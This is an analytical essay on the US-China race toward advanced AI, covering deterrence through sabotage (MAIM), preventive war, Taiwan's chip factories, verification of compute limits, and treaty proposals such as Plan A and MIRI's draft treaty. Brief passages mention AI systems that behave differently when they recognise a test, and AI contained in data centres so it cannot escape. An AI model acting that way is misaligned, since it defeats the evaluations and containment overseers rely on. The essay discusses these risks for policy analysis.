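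Later studies fall between the two. Susan Sample found in the 1990s that arms races made disputes between great powers more likely to become wars, but that the link largely disappeared after 1945. In 2005 Douglas Gibler and two colleagues found that long-standing rivals were more likely to fight if they had been in an arms race. It's hard to tell how much of this was caused by the weapons, because governments also arm when they already expect to fight.

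The evidence from after 1945 is the most relevant to the United States and China, and it is fairly reassuring. But nuclear weapons are a likely reason the record improved after 1945, and some people expect AI to undermine nuclear deterrence.

### A threat to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that fear of a shift in power could keep the peace. They predict that if any country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every country expects this, none will have much reason to try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

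In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors give a shorter version of their argument. If China were close to an AI that could improve itself, they write, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to the United States. They want governments to discuss in advance what they would find intolerable, and to begin with mild sabotage so that the other side has time to back down.

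The comparison with nuclear weapons can mislead. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country following this strategy would disrupt a project before any attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States has been more cautious even with a country that was only close to getting them. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. They decided against it, though China was far weaker then than it is now, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

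### Seeing a rival's progress and drawing a line

A government can threaten a dangerous project only if it knows the project exists. Hendrycks and Khoja think such projects are easy to detect at present, because the best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most labs have such poor security that foreign spies can learn what the labs are doing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that developers may learn to spread their work across many sites or conceal it.

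It is harder to find out what the models inside a data centre can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, points out that even developers often can't predict a new model's abilities. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training. Satellite photographs of data centres would not have revealed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026.

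Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make countries accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this objection by saying that governments would start with ordinary spying and agree on inspections later. That could work if spies learned enough to make the early threats believable.

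Each side also needs to know what would provoke the other. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. He thinks such a project would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. MIRI doubts they would have that long, and also expects AI to take over research gradually, so a leader could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. This shift has arguably begun. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents already played a crucial role in building AI, which might be an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

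Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

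Those are good reasons to think a government doesn't need to publish a precise line. But unlike an attack on a power grid, AI progress builds up through ordinary business. American companies train a better model every few months, so an American government could cross China's line without realising it.

### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, since developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and replace lost hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

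An attack can also drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government greatly expanded its secret work on a bomb. International inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War in 1991. If AI developers responded the same way, rivals would find their next project harder to detect.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a country from continuing its AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a country loses about as much by halting its programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. If sabotage would succeed 80% of the time, a country that carries on still has a 20% chance of superintelligence, which it would lose by stopping. The threat works only if sabotage would also do damage beyond the AI programme, or if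 stopping brings some reward, such as the rival stopping too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined leader. The leader would have to protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other countries would learn how aggressive it was.

A delay could matter a great deal when leads are short. Sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would nearly erase their average lead of seven months. But the United States could damage Chinese projects in return, and then neither would gain on the other. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares a losing country to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

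### Whether retaliation would stay limited

China would also have to consider how the United States might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a serious enough cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid supports this worry, because if vague American threats deter attacks on the grid, they may also deter attacks on American data centres.

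A country could try to avoid retaliation by attacking secretly. Mueller accepts that threats do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but he thinks attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects. The safest kinds of sabotage may therefore be too weak to stop a superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI could imitate another country's hackers, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

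In a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney roughly estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he thought there was a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's guesses, and the result would range from 8% if each were 20 percentage points lower to 58% if each were 20 points higher.

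The argument that rivals have a motive for sabotage is much stronger than the argument that sabotage would lead to a stable peace. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, American and Chinese cyber forces are probably already preparing for attacks on each other's data centres, because that is their job. But stability also requires both sides to read each other correctly in a crisis, and neither has been through a crisis over AI.

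Other researchers would rather make sabotage less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry so resilient that attacking it would achieve little. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance as well as resilience.

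This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection of data centres as an escalation. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security at AI labs, so that foreign governments can see what the labs are doing. But weak security would also make the models easier to steal. Protection seems the better choice for a country that expects an attack anyway, though a rival might decide to strike before the protection is finished.

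### When a preventive attack is most likely

A direct attack by a government that has given up on deterrence would be more dangerous than sabotage. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three ways in which this could happen and judged war unlikely in all of them. They consider four things:

- how large and fast a shift in power leaders expect
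- how well an attack would prevent it
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), puts the risk of attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is greater still if they also expect the changes to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, trailing countries have time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

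Burdette and Demelash also think a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Although the trailing country has more to fear, it would have to attack a nuclear power over a technology that might never work and that its own leaders might not yet believe in. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new weapons. It would also be the declining side, like the strong but fearful states in Copeland's theory, because its monopoly would end when a rival caught up. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when only it had nuclear weapons, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans wanted to.

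Chinese leaders may also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that they might let the Americans make the first discoveries, then copy those discoveries and try to make better use of them. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. But he warns that desperation can make governments reckless, as it did Japan's in 1941. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that a government that saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

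Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more likely to attack a rival's projects. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but Rendall and colleagues note that they may also ignore the risk of losing control of AI. Keeping leaders ignorant for the sake of peace would be a mistake, because they could learn about the danger suddenly during a crisis.

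National pride could make such a crisis harder to settle. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that leaders may refuse to give up any of their country's autonomy, even when international cooperation requires it, because they believe deeply in that autonomy or fear looking unpatriotic.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is the most obvious place where competition over AI could turn into war. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips there, including the bulk of Nvidia's AI chips. A blockade or invasion would cut off much of the American supply without an attack on American soil. The TIME article calls this dependence a "glaring vulnerability".

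American export controls have made Taiwan's chip factories less valuable to China, which can't freely buy the best chips they make. If China expected a large American lead to leave it powerless, its leaders might think they had less to lose than the United States from a halt in production. But China still imports many other chips from Taiwan. It would probably gain little by capturing the factories, which need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep running.

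Halting production would also be a slow way to stop American AI, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need about three and a half years to overcome the 11-to-one disadvantage forecast under tighter export controls. That would be too late to stop a superintelligence that was a few months away. An attack would make more sense to leaders who expected a long race and were already willing to fight for Taiwan.

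Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. AI is therefore more likely to worsen a crisis that began over Taiwan's political status than to cause a war alone. Mueller notes that once the United States and China were fighting over the island for any reason, either might attack the other's AI industry. Delaney agrees that strikes on American data centres would then seem less outlandish.

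TSMC is now building factories in Arizona, which will make the United States less dependent on Taiwan for chips. This could make Taiwan less safe if Chinese leaders concluded that Americans had less reason to defend it.

### What other countries might do

Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but a weak AI industry, so unlike China, it has little hope of catching up with the United States. Delaney thinks this gives Russia more reason than China to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove this danger, and might increase it if Russian leaders expected the two countries to share control of the most powerful AI.

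Most countries can't threaten a superpower, so they must choose between joining a leader, building their own AI, and working with others to restrain both sides. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East and found that states usually joined forces against whoever threatened them most. They seldom sided with the threatening state, though weak states without useful allies were more likely to do so. He also found that states considered a powerful country's location and intentions, not just its strength. That helps explain why Britain's neighbours did not unite against its industrial lead, while Britain, France and Russia drew together against Germany.

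Many countries have already moved closer to the United States or China. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy the American government, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The following year the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a huge complex of data centres in Abu Dhabi. China has attracted other countries with open models and its new world AI organisation. Joining a leader is the quickest way to get good AI, but it leaves a country dependent on that leader. It also doesn't protect the country if the leader loses control of its AI, a danger that Hendrycks and Khoja think would alarm even the leader's friends.

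Building AI at home is politically safer but very expensive. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. That €20 billion is less than a twentieth of what American firms spent on AI in 2025. Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative for smaller countries, but only while the best developers keep releasing them.

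Some countries have much more influence over the race than their size suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the materials used in chipmaking. If these countries worked together, they could slow the growth of computing power in any country that depends on their products.

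The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would find it difficult to restrain both superpowers equally. China already can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines or the newest memory, so a new embargo on them would mainly hurt the United States. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops for protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. To put similar pressure on China, the three countries would have to restrict its access to other goods or to their own markets, and China could respond by cutting off the rare earths that their factories need.

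## What managing the race would involve

Any limits on the AI race would have to come mainly from the United States and China, because other countries have little chance of restraining both. "Managing" the race can mean anything from a telephone line between the two governments to a complete halt. The table below lists measures from least to most demanding.

| Measure | What each country gives up | What the other must check |
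|---|---|---|
| Hotline and incident notices | Some secrecy about accidents | Almost nothing |
| Shared safety research | Some know-how | Very little |
| Ban on one use, such as AI control of nuclear launch | One military option | Software inside secret weapon systems |
| Limits on training or compute | Speed, and secrecy about data centres | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Joint project | Separate control of its best AI | Chips, and whether anyone runs a rival project in secret |
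| Mutual halt | Better AI, and any hope of winning | Chips, and research that needs few of them |

### From hotlines to a halt

A hotline between governments costs little to set up. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line. But a hotline works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

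Rivals have also shared ideas about safety. In 1962 an American official publicly described locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. At a Washington event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could try the methods on its own models. The leader would give up some of its advantage, though, because AI that reliably does what its developers want is also more useful to an army.

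A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons should be easy to accept, because few leaders want to lose control of them. Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note recent assurances from several countries, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker country that feared a first strike might want an AI version. Other countries could hardly check whether it had one, because launch software is among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for more than fifteen years.

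Governments could slow the development of the most advanced AI by capping the size of training runs, the number of chips or the abilities of the models. But each would need to know that its rival was keeping to the same cap.

In a joint project, several countries would build the most advanced AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively prefers this option in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A joint project could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but he worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions. He thinks it is more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and would require fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. But China would be less likely to join, and the project might then race against China.

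A mutual halt would still be difficult to check. People would keep using existing models in large data centres, so inspectors would have to distinguish running an old model from training a new one. Scientists using very few chips could also keep looking for better methods.

### Why arms control is rare

Two countries in an arms race could often save a lot of money by both building less, but they seldom agree to. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own country win a war.

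Suppose a government will sign a treaty only if its inspectors can visit at least 50 of its rival's military sites, because fewer visits could miss a secret weapons programme. The rival can safely open only 30, because more visits would show the inspectors' country how to attack it. The two governments can't agree on a number, so both keep arming even though both would prefer the treaty. If a new sensor let inspectors find any secret programme in 20 visits, they could agree on any number from 20 to 30.

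Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had good reason to worry about inspectors. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. The same problem hurt the Baruch Plan, which would have revealed Soviet targets to the American air force.

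AI looks especially hard to limit. The same chips can be used to run a shop's chatbot or plan an air campaign. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is hardest to limit when its civilian and military uses look alike and it is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look very closely, and much of what they see is sensitive.

Political change can make a deal possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest makes rivals less sure what to expect from each other. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may then turn them into a written agreement with light monitoring. Those that had expected to be deceived may risk a treaty with intensive inspections.

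### Battleships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors and didn't need them, because battleships are enormous and take years to build. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. All five agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the talks, so the Americans knew that Japan, which was asking for 70% of their strength, would accept 60%.

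The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, built or under construction, and the treaty kept most of his plan. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, though some of that fall would have happened anyway after the First World War. Japan, which had been spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy, also saved a great deal.

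The competition moved to ships that the treaty hardly restricted. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could build, so countries built many more of them, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over the limit. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Carriers later made battleships obsolete.

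Many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult. In December 1934 Japan announced it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later. Japan then secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had permitted. Still, the treaty had spared its members an expensive battleship race for 14 years.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only 200 interceptors, at two sites. With defences this limited, neither country needed a much larger arsenal to get through them. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how Nixon's government used the missile-defence treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. Officials who disagreed about what arms control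 was for could therefore support the same treaty.

Each country checked the other mainly with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. These could count launchers but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more of them to each missile.

The defence treaty survived a Soviet violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the treaty forbade it. American officials complained, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

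NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the American government is slow to act against cheating because it wants to protect negotiations. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this, since it took six years to settle, but the government did complain, and the radar never became operational. An article in War on the Rocks reviews a wider range of treaties and concludes that arms control is possible even when relations are tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

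### What inspectors could count

AI chips are fairly easy to track when they leave the factory, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Large clusters of them are also hard to hide. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that American and Chinese investigators could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

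The missing 1.5% could still matter. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a country could hide 300,000. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about two days. The country could not keep up with a far larger legal industry for long, but it could train a dangerous model if somebody found a much more efficient method. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains quite uncertain about them.

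Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to find out without showing them everything:

1. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre turn the data into short codes, called hashes. Nobody can work out the data from a hash, but any change in the data would change the hash.
2. The developer keeps the original data.
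3. Later, an auditor picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks whether the computation obeyed the rules, while keeping the data private.

Random checks can catch large-scale cheating even when auditors check only a small share of the records. If they check 1% of the records and a cheat has to falsify 1,000 of them, the chance of escaping is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A cheat who had to falsify only ten would escape about 90% of the time.

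If such a system worked, it would weaken the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors could check that a rival was obeying the rules without learning much else. Each country would still need to trust the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the need for chips that both countries trust, partly by separating the powerful computers that repeat the work from very simple devices that protect the secrets. It also warns that checking only totals, such as the amount of computing used for training, probably wouldn't stop a determined cheat.

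Another approach is to slow the connections between racks of chips. A model in use sends out mostly text, but chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging large updates. At ten megabytes a second, sending one full update to a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at one byte each, would take more than a day. Researchers are learning to train with less communication. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training spread over scattered computers has so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the largest projects.

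Some of this technology is still at an early stage. Inspectors might want to wipe a rack's memory regularly so that nobody could gradually build a new model there. In a first test, the engineering company Amodo Design took about a day to wipe one rack and apparently missed more than 100 terabytes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment for Plan A would probably take one or two years to prepare.

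Algorithms are much harder to control than chips, because researchers can carry them abroad in their heads, as Samuel Slater did with the designs of cotton machinery. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit on compute less effective. If software improvements keep doubling the effectiveness of compute every six months, then in five years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes about a thousand times as much compute.

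Inspectors would also struggle to check AI that runs on small devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons such as drones. An army would have to let a rival examine the weapons it planned to use against that rival. Limits on large-scale training are more realistic, and Harack thinks research now could make them cheaper and less threatening to national security.

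### Three proposals

In January 2026 MacAskill's research group, Forethought, published his idea for a global convention. The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. A panel of experts would decide when that moment had come, using economic data and tests of AI systems. Any country that also paused, and let others check, could send delegates to a conference to draft treaties on limits to AI development, new weapons, resources in space and protecting democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

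The United States would lose little by pausing if its lead was several months. MacAskill wants the pause to happen late enough that politicians can see what is coming, but early enough that other countries can still put pressure on the leading country. He expects the United States to make most of the final decisions, which makes the plan more acceptable to Americans but gives other countries less reason to trust it. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, nobody could hold a dominant United States to its promises.

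The AI Futures Project wants a longer and much more detailed agreement. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a "Plan A" that the group recommends but doesn't predict. In the story, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They first declare their chips and stop all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes in data centres that both countries inspect, and both raise the permitted level of capability at the same pace.

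Companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that they would not release their best models for anyone to download. In the mid-2030s the two countries would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep it inside data centres it could not escape and use it to research how to control more capable systems.

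To discourage cheating, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country could quickly attack the other's data centres, or their owner would destroy them to avoid losing them to its rival. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan goes further than the threats of sabotage in MAIM because each country would deliberately make its AI industry easy to destroy.

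The AI Futures Project prefers this to a long halt because it doubts any agreement will last. The START treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons covered about three decades but have lapsed, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. A halt would also give secret projects more time to catch up. The group would favour a halt if it thought the agreement would be stable and that more capable AI would help little with safety research.

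The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt dangerous AI advances while keeping today's AI available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes doing this through a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would take about five years to reach the training limit, so small groups could not easily exceed it in secret.

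MIRI would also ban research that could make superintelligence possible with less compute. Article IX of its draft treaty would place auditors in high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. Under Article X, governments would pass on what their intelligence agencies discovered. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could act against it, ultimately by force. MIRI thinks its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accepts that they lack the political will.

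| | MacAskill's convention | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on AI | One-month pause, then new treaties | Slower progress, with superintelligence in 2040 | No dangerous advances until they are safe |
| When it starts | When experts expect an intelligence explosion | Late 2020s | As soon as possible |
| Who decides | Mainly the United States | The United States and China, by bargaining | An international agency and its members |
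| Hardest thing to check | Whether everyone has really paused | Nearly all AI chips | Chips and scientific research |
| Response to cheating | Exclusion from the conference | Destruction of data centres | Pressure, and ultimately force |

MacAskill's plan is the easiest to start, but it leaves the most to be decided later. MIRI's plan would protect best against superintelligence if it held, but it would require the most intrusive policing of scientists. Plan A would require less policing of research, but both countries would have to keep cooperating while AI became much more powerful.

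### Objections

Cheating could be more dangerous under Plan A than without it. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that the growing stock of chips could fuel a faster intelligence explosion. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

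Davidson also doubts that either country would carry out its threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. If the Americans had already copied their new model to a safe place, China would have wrecked much of its economy and still be behind. He leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly, because a country can add chips later much more easily than it can give them up. The drawback is that better software is easier to steal and use in a secret project than a large stock of chips.

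Countries could also honestly disagree about what is safe. In one episode of Plan A, China wants to allow a new training method that American experts want to ban, and the two presidents settle the matter by arguing and threatening each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable without a procedure for settling disputes. A member of the Plan A team replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions. One possibility is a permanent commission like the one used under the 1972 missile agreements, where the United States and the Soviet Union discussed suspected violations in private.

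An agreement could also freeze the current ranking of countries. A halt today would leave the United States ahead, and China might come to resent that as Japan resented the naval ratio. Plan A would instead shrink the American lead. Before the agreement, the United States would have 80% of the world's AI compute and China 8%. By 2040 they would have 35% and 20%, and China would also know all the American algorithms. Davidson fears that China could then win a new race if the agreement collapsed. China has reason to reject a halt and the United States has reason to reject Plan A, so a workable deal would probably have to trade one kind of advantage for another, as in 1972, when the Soviet Union kept more missile launchers while the United States led in fitting several warheads to one missile.

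China may not think it needs a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in many other industries and may not believe that an eight-month American lead in AI would leave it powerless. The Plan A team accepts this but says that a smaller American lead would give the United States more reason to want an agreement.

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI, including cures for diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would allow about 300 million preventable deaths, equal to nearly 4% of everyone now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than four percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is below 1% would therefore expect the delay to do far more harm than good, unless they also count future generations,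 which would justify a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

Plan A would cause less delay than this example suggests, because people would have very capable AI long before 2040. Under the plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Those figures come from forecasts of extremely fast progress. If AI turns out to be less powerful, people would give up less by slowing down, but they would also have less reason to do it.

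One objection, more personal than the others, is that a government with access to large data centres could read what people asked their AI, even if the rules for chips there didn't affect anyone's laptop. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would reserve only about a thousandth of its permitted compute for services that kept no records or only sometimes kept them. The team replied that the plan would still work if the private share were much larger. Citizens would still have to trust governments not to reduce that share later.

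Managing the race could also concentrate power inside each country. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's control over China even if the agreement prevented China from dominating the world. He adds that an American president could not simply order such a plan, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending and courts protect property. These limits on the president make the plan harder to carry out, but they also protect against concentrated power, and an American government would weaken them if it took direct control of AI.

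### What governments have agreed

Trump and Xi took a small step toward managing the race when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither government had said what kind of incident would be serious enough to warrant a warning. The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

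Xi told the summit that AI should always remain "under human control". But analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both governments see AI as central to their economic and military competition. Some companies acted on their own that month. OpenAI paused its most advanced training, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

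In a speech before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the November round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

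On 17 November, the day before the summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen began, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Even if the talks achieved everything Bessent described, they would produce only a hotline and some shared safety research. Neither country would have to slow down, limit its chips or admit inspectors.

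Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks it is still worth starting with limited talks, because Chinese officials need approval from the top before they can discuss much. He suggests beginning with incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Washington event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicted that governments would be less willing to pay for costly inspections of AI than of nuclear weapons while AI security was a low priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

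On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement in 2027, called the "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure rules would extend incident notices to more countries. The independent checks could go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, but only if governments made them compulsory and let outsiders see the most advanced models. As proposed, the compact sets no limit on training, compute or capability.
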